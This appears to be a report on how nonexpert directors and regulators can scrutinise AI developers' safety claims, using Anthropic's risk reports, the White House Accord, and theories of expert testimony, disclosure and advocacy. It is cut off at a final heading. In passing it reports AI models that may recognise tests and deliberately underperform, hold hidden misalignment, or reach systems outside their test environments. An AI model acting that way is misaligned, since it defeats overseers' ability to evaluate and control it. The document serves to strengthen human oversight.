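# How nonexpert boards and regulators can test the safety claims of AI developers

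## Who judges AI safety claims, and what they are told

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish assessments, written by their own scientists and engineers, of how dangerous those models are. Company directors, trustees, regulators and legislators then have to decide whether to believe these assessments, though few of them could rerun the tests or read the code. In this report, a *safety claim* is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or a procedure keeps some risk acceptably low. An *overseer* is a person or body that must accept or reject such a claim without having done the technical work.

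Overseers can test a developer's safety claim in five main ways. They can ask the developer a fixed set of questions and record the answers, commission someone to argue that the claim is false or unproven, hire a technical adviser who reports to them, watch a red team attack the system, or agree on the measure and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. Each method is useful to the extent that it stops false claims from passing.

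A director may read in a board paper that the risk from a new model is "very low", a phrase that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used several times. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In a later report, on Claude Mythos Preview, it described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its document on Claude Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, it raised its estimate to "low".

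A careful director could have caught the June slip by comparing two pages. Working out which of the two words the evidence supported is much harder, partly because there is so much to read. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and a new report comes out every three to six months.

### The documents and their terms

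An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. A *red team* is a group assigned to make a system or its safeguards fail. Developers publish the results of both, along with their conclusions about the model, in a *system card* that accompanies a new model. In a *risk report*, a developer covers all its relevant models up to a given date and argues that they pose a particular level of risk. Anthropic's report of 14 August, for example, covered events only up to 15 July. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that gap would have been fine a year earlier but had since become rather long.

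A *safety framework* is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires some action. Developers write the thresholds and can change them. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

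### Four kinds of safety claim

These documents mix claims of very different sorts, and the evidence that would expose a false one differs just as much.

A capability claim concerns what a model cannot do. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model would functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

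The claim is false if a skilled outsider gets the model to do the expert's work, however many earlier attempts failed. Failed attempts prove much less, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it too little time, or the model may have recognized the test and held back. Sometimes the developer also gives its reasons for the claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again ruled out CB-2, partly because the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Evidence that those weaknesses had gone would make the claim less credible, even if nobody had built anything dangerous.

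An outside evaluator's agreement helps support a developer's safety claim, but how much depends on what the evaluator saw. The research organization METR tests models for the ability to work autonomously. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but stressed its uncertainty. It based that view on ordinary programming access to the model and on information Anthropic supplied through a questionnaire and a researcher interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

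A safeguard claim is about what a protective measure stops. Anthropic wrote of Claude Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and one working example would show that the safeguards can fail. Anthropic's statement describes the result of a search, so it would still be true if a critical jailbreak existed and the company's testers had missed it. A director who reads it as "no such jailbreak exists" is relying on a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

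Safeguards can also fail by being switched off. Over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the August risk report. If a director had heard during those months that the filters covered all use of the company's models, a record of where the filters were running would have exposed the error. A red team attacking the filters would not have exposed it, because they might have worked perfectly wherever they were running.

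A process claim concerns what people did. For example, according to *Section 1* of a public digest of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review before letting its own staff use the model, the first time it had done so. Evidence against such a claim would consist of dated records, access logs, and the recollections of people who should have attended, all of which are familiar to any auditor.

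Process claims do turn out to be false, sometimes in small ways. In the June corrections, Anthropic acknowledged that it had described a change to the grading of one test, BenchCAD, that the runs behind its published scores did not yet include. The error mattered little, and the company published the correction itself. But someone could have checked the original statement by comparing the date of the change with the dates of the runs, without knowing how BenchCAD works. Overseers without technical training are probably least disadvantaged when checking claims of this kind.

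The fourth kind is the overall judgment of risk, the "very low" in the director's papers. No single observation is likely to refute it. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against it but would come too late, and a year without one is likely whether the risk is very low or merely low. In practice, a critic has to challenge the argument that supports the judgment.

The August risk report makes that possible because it divides Anthropic's case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that remains unknown is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that, if such misalignment existed, the company's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Even from these headings, a reader with no technical training can see that the case depends heavily on Claim 3, because the company itself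 rates the fallback as weak.

Claim 3 in turn rests on four supporting claims, all worded more weakly than "very unlikely". Anthropic uses "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a flaw. One possible shared flaw is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which Anthropic says in the report's limitations section may be more common than it believes. If models behave well because they know they are being watched, reassuring results from earlier models and from current tests could both be wrong for the same reason.

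Nonexperts can also test a claim by asking what evidence is missing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong of Anthropic's report, notes that the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute when it published the report. The analysis lists this as a caveat to Claim 2, that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

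Critics of an overall judgment more often show that it lacks support than that it is wrong. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this claim, and raised significant issues with its analytical rigor. The risk may still have been very low. An overseer who receives a review like this learns that the developer has not made its case, but must decide what to do without knowing whether the risk is low.

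By contrast, Anthropic attributed its later move from "very low" to "low" on misalignment risk to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Events can therefore shift an overall judgment, though in this case the developer decided by how much.

Overall judgments have also become more prominent. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on thresholds that a model either crosses or does not, and more on assessments of overall risk, according to *Section 2* of the same digest. There is a reasonable case for this change, because the newest models reach the top score on many of the concrete tests. But it also means that overseers receive more of their information as overall judgments, which are the hardest kind to check.

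### The overseers in December 2026

The board of directors is closest to the developer and usually acts through a committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Directors can question management and see internal documents, but they depend on management for most of what they know.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees therefore judge safety claims largely through the directors they choose.

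The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand information from them and to evaluate their models itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, test models by agreement with developers. Both employ specialists who do technical work, so they fit the definition of an overseer poorly, unlike the ministers, officials and legislators who read their findings. Neither institute can stop a release. The US national security agencies that may see new models early under an executive order of June 2026 cannot stop one either. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme that gives the government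 no authority to approve or block a launch.

California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers there. Congress has passed nothing comparable. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that federal law should take over the substance of recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

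### The White House Accord

At the federal level the main instrument is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The document consists of a page of text and a page of signatures, and most of the wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company undertakes to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

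1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company remedies any problems.
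3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the teams running the controls, receives their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies what they find.

The clause on hacking followed recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of cases in which models under test had reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

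In the third layer, an auditor who confirms that a company's monitoring works as intended has checked only a safeguard claim and perhaps some process claims. The auditor has not been asked whether the model lacks a dangerous capability, or whether "very low" accurately describes the risk. Those questions go to the board committee, and the Accord does not provide the committee with its own expert.

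Nothing in the Accord is legally enforceable. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump explained to reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, which is close to the problem overseers face. The signatories accepted that it might make sense over time to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, and they committed to the layers whether or not that happens. Amodei stressed to reporters that the pact was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

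The original text had no dates. The administration's AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on a set with the six companies on 3 December (Musk's company now appearing as SpaceX). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from the White House statement:

| What each company has committed to | Deadline |
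| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

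The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies promise only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also does not define who is qualified to act as auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then reports favorably on them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check her observation against the Accord, which is one page long.

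Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the hiring deadline by hiring its auditor on the last day of December. If its board committee then meets at the end of January, the auditor will have had at most a month to audit the company against minimum standards it may have only just put in place. At that first meeting, the directors may have little besides management's own account to help them judge whether the company has complied.

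## What a test by a nonexpert can and cannot show

A board committee in that position has to decide whom to believe before it can decide what to believe. The problem is an old one: in Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked the modern version. When two experts disagree, can a novice have good reason to trust one over the other while remaining a novice? He listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

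1. The arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Ratings by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials.
4. Signs of interest or bias.
5. The experts' track records.

A novice has trouble judging an expert's argument because much of it consists of statements that only another expert can check, and because it is hard for a novice to tell how strongly those statements support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how two experts respond to objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, which a coached witness can also give. The comparison requires a second expert, and directors reading a risk report often hear only from the developer.

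Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded work on more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Still, because so few company-funded studies reach unfavorable conclusions, a reader learns little from knowing only that one did not.

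All five kinds of evidence take some judgment to use, and critics of Goldman argue that this judgment is itself a form of expertise. A director who cannot assess a bioweapons evaluation may not know which qualifications matter for assessing one, or whether a critic's objection is relevant. She could ask an adviser, but she would need the same judgment to choose one.

Goldman's best reply is that a novice can check an expert's track record. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something special. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch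 for others, including people they have trained, so the novice's trust in those others still rests on something she saw herself. Goldman admits that novices often have no chance to check a track record. A juror, for example, cannot research the witnesses' past testimony.

Nonexperts can check some AI safety claims by waiting to see whether a prediction comes true. If a developer states that no outsider will get past a certain safeguard in the next three months, a board director can find out after three months whether anyone has reported doing so. She can't check an overall judgment that risk is "very low" in this way. Developers also release new models every few months, and a good record on one model may not carry over to the next.

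A reviewer's record of being right can also mislead. If nine in ten safety claims are true, a reviewer who approves everything will be right nine times in ten. Goldman's examples avoid this problem because an astronomer or a doctor has to pick one answer out of many, and is unlikely to pick the right one by luck. A safety reviewer often chooses between two answers, so her record on the claims that turned out to be false is much more informative than her overall score.

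Overseers can also ask how an expert came to know something. Goldman compares the novice with a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and how good his eyesight is. A director can ask what an outside evaluator had access to and for how long, who paid, and who could edit the report. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 includes some of this information.

### The false-pass rate

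The *false-pass rate* of a test is the share of false claims that would still pass it. Together with the share of true claims that pass, it determines how much an overseer should learn from a favorable result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the calculation:

odds that the claim is false after a pass = odds before × (share of false claims that pass ÷ share of true claims that pass)

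In an example with invented rates, 100 of 1,000 safety claims are false, and management writes a favorable report on 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. That makes 855 true claims and 60 false ones with favorable reports. A favorable report therefore lowers the chance a director should assign to a claim being false only from 10% to 6.6% (60 in 915), because management also writes favorable reports on most of the false claims.

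Suppose someone then runs a second, independent test, and 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones pass it. About 812 true claims and 6 false ones pass both tests, and the chance that a claim that passes both is false falls to 0.7%. This result depends heavily on the second test's false-pass rate. Throughout the table, 95% of true claims pass the second test.

| False claims that pass the second test | Chance that a claim is false after passing both |
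| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 6.6% |

In the last row, true and false claims pass equally often, so the director learns nothing from the test. She learns more as the gap between the two pass rates widens.

How reassuring a pass is depends on the ratio between the rates at which true and false claims pass. If a very severe test passed half of true claims and 5% of false ones, a pass would be about as reassuring as in the first row. But a failure would be much weaker evidence against the claim, which would have only a 12% chance of being false, compared with 56% after failing the test in the first row. An overseer who wants to learn from both outcomes needs a wide gap between the two rates.

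The result also depends on the starting figure. A director who first thought that 30% of such claims were false would still see a 2.8% chance that this one is false after both favorable results. Deciding whether 0.7% or 2.8% is low enough is a separate step, which depends on the harm a false claim could do.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

The calculation assumes that the second test can catch false claims that management missed. A second reviewer who only rereads the developer's data may be unable to catch them. For example, if the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, the data will look the same to her as they did to management, and she will approve the claim as readily as if it were true. Her approval then leaves the chance that the claim is false at 6.6%.

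Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule. He calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of an expert if that person is just as likely to agree with the expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Such a person's agreement adds no evidence that the expert is right, even if they agree only 80% or 40% of the time, and the agreement of ten such people adds none either.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) objects that Goldman's principle about such followers is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an unjustified assumption. A follower's agreement does sometimes help. If a reviewer signs off only on data from teams she has found reliable, her signature is some evidence of a team's reliability, even though she ran no tests. But an overseer would need to know that she sometimes refuses to sign.

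In practice, rereading usually falls somewhere in between. A careful reader might find arithmetic mistakes or conclusions that go beyond the results. If she caught one in five of the false claims that management had approved, and still passed 95% of the true ones, the director's 6.6% would fall to 5.6%, which is a useful reduction but still far from 0.7%.

Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to do better. She can bypass the first expert, for example by running her own experiment. Or she can start from his reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only if those objections fail. Either way, her value depends on catching false claims that management has already approved, which are probably harder to spot. A test that catches 90% of ordinary errors may catch a far smaller share of these.

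### Treating silence as bad news

An overseer with no second expert can still learn from what a developer leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained how with the example of a monopolist who sells closed boxes, each holding zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be vague about it, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterward. If he promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since he could have promised seven and charged more if it held seven. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

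A seller with a full box of 100 apples gains by saying so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by speaking, and so on down to the empty box, until everyone discloses. Each seller can always reveal the exact number and get the price for it. A vague statement could earn more only if sellers with better and worse boxes both made it. But buyers would then pay an average price, and the seller with the better box would earn more by revealing the exact number.

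Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a skeptical decision maker may be able to learn the truth from a single self-interested source, without hearing from rivals, if she thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the source's interests. For a board, this suggests treating an unanswered question as though the answer were bad.

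With AI developers, the weakest assumption is that the seller knows what is in the box. A developer may not know whether its model can do something dangerous, because nobody has tested it properly or because the model behaved differently under test. Some developers may therefore be silent only because they don't know, and those with bad news can pass for them by staying silent too. Suppose that half of the apple sellers have never counted, that buyers cannot tell which half, and that every number of apples is equally likely. A seller who said nothing would then be paid for about 41 apples, so every seller who had counted fewer would keep quiet. Developers would likewise have a reason not to test their models.

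A board can partly fix this by first asking whether the developer ran the test, then asking for the result. Whether it ran the test is a process claim, and the developer does know the answer. If the developer says it ran the test but withholds the result, the board can reasonably assume the worst.

Grossman also assumes that buyers can verify the seller's statement afterward at almost no cost. His counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. A developer's claim that a risk is "very low" is also too vague to check. For such cases Grossman proposes a warranty. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers can treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. A developer could plausibly offer a warranty against a narrow, observable failure, such as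 a working jailbreak, but a warranty against catastrophe would not be credible because the damage might exceed everything the company owns.

The third assumption is that the listener knows what to ask. Grossman concedes in a footnote that his theorem loses its force when product quality is so vague that the buyer doesn't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist some of whose customers are unaware that a product might have adverse effects. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because disclosure would alert customers who were not worried. Similarly, a director who has never heard of evaluation awareness will not notice that a report omits it.

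Requiring developers to disclose everything does not solve the problem either. Grossman argued that broad disclosure laws lead sellers to publish enormous amounts of material, some of it irrelevant, in case a buyer later sues. Buyers then have to interpret it and may no longer be able to tell a good seller from a bad one. Few directors will read all of a long risk report and notice what is missing.

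### Hearing from the other side

An overseer who does not know what to ask could bring in someone who does and who wants the claim to fail. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information when the listener is naive or badly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce how much the listener needs to know, because each side has a reason to produce evidence the other would prefer to hide.

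In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) reached a related result for advice that comes without proof. In their model, a single expert who knows the truth perfectly but wants to steer the decision withholds a good deal of information. Adding a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction. It always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and with a chance for rebuttal the listener can learn everything. On this account, a board that has heard from the chief scientist gains nothing by also hearing from the head of product if both want to release the model.

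That conclusion depends on the details of the model. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* describes a setting in which the decision maker delegates to the experts, and a second expert can help even with the same bias as the first or a stronger one. The decision maker even prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. The safer lesson for boards is to know which way each adviser is biased.

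In the models so far, the experts already have their information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks who will look for it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that the argument in *Advocates* starts from the difficulty of paying people for good information, since it is easier to reward them according to the decision that follows.

Suppose that a board has set a release date for a model and hires one investigator to look for reasons to delay the release and reasons to bring it forward, with a bonus if the date changes. Once she finds a reason for delay, she has every reason to stop looking, because a good reason for an earlier release would cancel it out, the board would keep its date, and she would get no bonus.

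Two investigators, each with a bonus for moving the date in one direction, do not have this conflict. Suppose each search takes one unit of effort and has a 30% chance of finding evidence. Each investigator earns her bonus if she finds evidence and the other does not, which happens 21% of the time, so a bonus worth about 4.8 units of effort makes her search worthwhile. A single investigator who has to commit in advance to both searches would need a bonus of about 8.3 units, because evidence from the second search would often cancel evidence from the first. If each search had a better than even chance of success, no bonus tied to the decision would persuade a single investigator to do both.

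Beniers and colleagues add that it can be cheaper to have the advocates work in turn, as when a spending ministry argues for its budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The second advocate knows what the first has found, and the decision maker can set the second advocate's reward accordingly. However, working in turn delays the decision or, if time is short, produces less evidence.

All of this depends on the critic being able to find the evidence. Critics of AI developers often cannot, because the logs, unreleased models and failed experiments are inside the company. By contrast, the experts in Krishna and Morgan's model know everything, and the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's can find hard evidence if they put in the effort. A critic without access may find nothing wrong whether the claim is true or false. In that case, a board that treats "the critic found nothing" as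 a pass will pass nearly every false claim, and it might do better to skip the test than to be reassured by it.

Boards may also have to choose between an adviser who shares their views and one who has better or more independent information. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who faces this trade-off in *The Choice of Political Advisors*. The like-minded adviser's information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, while the better-informed adviser is more biased. A friendly consultant who has read only the board papers resembles the first adviser. The second might be an outspoken opponent of the company who has tested the model himself, and he is often the better choice for catching false claims.

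The theory also assumes that advocates can hide evidence but cannot distort it. Vaccari (2023) examined competing advisers who can misreport, though doing so has some downside for them. The decision maker could still get full information, but only by holding odd beliefs, such as that an adviser who departs from the expected report is deliberately harming himself. A developer and a hostile critic can both distort what they say about a test that the board has not seen. Experiments are needed to measure how well real judges find the truth in debates.

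### Choosing what to check

A board short of time and expertise will check only a small part of what it hears. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein 2004) models a listener in this position. A speaker wants her to accept a request, and whether she should accept it depends on two facts that only he knows. She can check at most one of them. A rule sets what the speaker may say, which fact the listener checks, and when she accepts. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that gives her the best chance of deciding correctly.

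Suppose a request depends on two facts, each scored between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the first score and accepts the request if it is at least one half will accept 25% of unjustified requests and reject 25% of justified ones. If she lets the speaker choose which score she checks but requires it to be at least two thirds, she will accept only 22% of unjustified requests and reject only 11% of justified ones. The speaker's choice helps the listener because a high score on one fact can make up for a low score on the other.

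Safety claims often work differently, because every part has to be true. A filter has to work and be switched on. Suppose a claim has two parts and one is false. If the developer chooses which part to show, it can show the true one, and the false claim passes every time. If the overseer chooses a part at random after the developer has made its claim, the false claim passes half the time. A demonstration of Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, would not have revealed that they were off for contractors.

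A random check is less likely to find a flaw when a claim has more parts. If a claim has ten parts and one is flawed, checking one part at random misses the flaw nine times in ten, and checking three misses it seven times in ten. An overseer would do better to ask first which parts the conclusion depends on most, and choose from those.

The model also assumes that the speaker knows both facts and that a check settles the one it covers. Capability claims may meet neither condition, because the developer can be wrong about its own AI system, and a director who commissions another evaluation may get the same wrong answer. Process claims come much closer to meeting both. The company knows whether the review took place on the date it gave, and a director who asks for the attendance record and calls two of the people listed has a fair chance of finding out.

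## Structured questioning

In structured questioning, the overseer fixes a set of questions before she hears the developer's presentation, so that the presentation cannot influence what she asks. She then puts the questions to the developer, and the answers go into a record that someone can check. She can compare those answers with the company's files now and with events later. A director who asks for an attendance record and calls two of the people on it is already doing this on a small scale.

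Boards often use document checklists or open discussions, which can look similar to structured questioning. With a checklist, a director can confirm that a system card, a red-team report and a safety case exist. A company can have all three and still make a false safety claim, so a well-organized company will pass the check almost every time. In an open discussion after a presentation, management has chosen the subject, directors ask whatever occurs to them in the time left, and the minutes may record only that a discussion took place.

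Cross-examination is more probing than structured questioning, but it takes a skill that most directors lack in this field. A lawyer chooses each question based on the last answer and has to know enough to notice when an answer is wrong. With structured questioning, much of that work happens in advance, when someone who knows the subject can help write the questions. A director who doesn't know the subject can still ask them, see which ones the developer hasn't answered, and request the record behind any answer.

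### Questions for each part of a safety case

The list can follow the four parts of a safety case. The *claim* is what the developer wants the overseer to accept. The *evidence* consists of observations, such as test results and logs. The *argument* gives the reasons for thinking the evidence supports the claim, and the *assumptions* are what the argument needs but the developer has not shown. The table applies these parts to an invented case about a filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

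| Part | Invented example | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The filter keeps the risk of misuse very low. | Misuse by whom, and over what period? What would we see if this were false? |
| Evidence | Twenty testers spent two weeks attacking the filter and failed. | Who were they, and what access did they have? Which results are missing here? |
| Argument | Real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, so they will fail too. | Why does this result support this claim? What else could explain it? |
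| Assumptions | The filter runs on all traffic. | What has to be true for the argument to hold, and who last checked? |

In real safety cases, the main claim depends on smaller ones. In its August 2026 risk report, for instance, Anthropic divides Claim 5, that its precautions are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, into four parts. Three concern the company's own use of its models, and for these it calls prevention "likely". The fourth concerns use by outsiders, where Anthropic considers such harm less likely to arise but only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. A director can ask why the wording is weaker for the fourth part without knowing how any of the precautions work.

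Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has thought adequately about how harm could occur. Most of the other claims depend on this one, so it works as an assumption even though Anthropic lists it as a claim. A director can ask who outside the company has tried to add to the list of threats, and what they added. She can also match each limitation listed in the report to the claim it would weaken. For example, models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would weaken Claim 1, that they are unlikely to have strong ones. She can then ask how the overall judgment would change if the limitation turned out to be real.

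The argument linking a developer's evidence to its claim is the hardest part for a nonexpert to judge, but nonexperts can see some gaps between the two. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers three questions: what exactly is the developer claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? The paper applies these questions to GPQA, and a legislator can follow the reasoning without being able to answer the test's questions. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker support for a claim about specialized science in general, since the test leaves out fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It is largely inadequate as evidence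 of general reasoning ability.

Salaudeen and colleagues were mainly worried about companies that exaggerate what their models can do. Developers making safety claims usually risk the opposite mistake, which is to conclude from "the model failed our test" that "the model cannot do this". Two of Salaudeen and colleagues' more detailed questions still apply: whether the test covers all the relevant cases, and whether its results would hold in other settings. For example, a model that failed with two hours and no internet access might succeed with a week and a search engine.

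### Effective challenge

Good questions achieve little unless the person asking them has a reason to press for an answer and the power to act on it. Bank supervisors have dealt with this problem for years, because banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default, and few directors could rework the equations.

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models. The Federal Reserve's letter, SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle, defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

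A reviewer has the wrong incentives if her bonus depends on the launch, lacks competence if she cannot follow the statistics, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer her memo. These weaknesses compound. If a reviewer notices 80% of false claims, reports 80% of those she notices, and persuades management to act on 80% of those she reports, she stops only 51% of false claims.

Directors of an AI company have plenty of influence because they can withhold approval. But their incentives are mixed if they own shares, and most of them lack the competence to judge safety claims. A list of questions written by an expert partly makes up for that lack, but only for problems the expert foresaw.

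On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the term "effective challenge" and most of its meaning. It says challengers should be objective experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about change. Expertise and standing correspond to SR 11-7's competence and influence, while independence replaces incentives.

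The new guidance drops most of the practical detail. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the old text discussed at length separate reporting lines, pay, and explicit authority to challenge a model's developers. The agencies now say that the quality of a validation (a check that a model works as expected) depends on the rigor of the review rather than on organizational structure. They have a point, because a separate department can be lax. But nonexperts can read an organization chart far more easily than they can judge rigor, so the change removes something they could have checked.

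A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the new guidance, but the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion before. Orrick reports complaints that the 2011 guidance was working more like fixed rules than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks.

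The agencies also excluded generative AI (which produces content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks on its own) from SR 26-2, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot. Banks must govern generative and agentic AI through their general risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. The agencies wrote neither version of the guidance for AI developers, so a developer's board that wants effective challenge has to adopt the idea voluntarily.

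### The survey of sixteen employees

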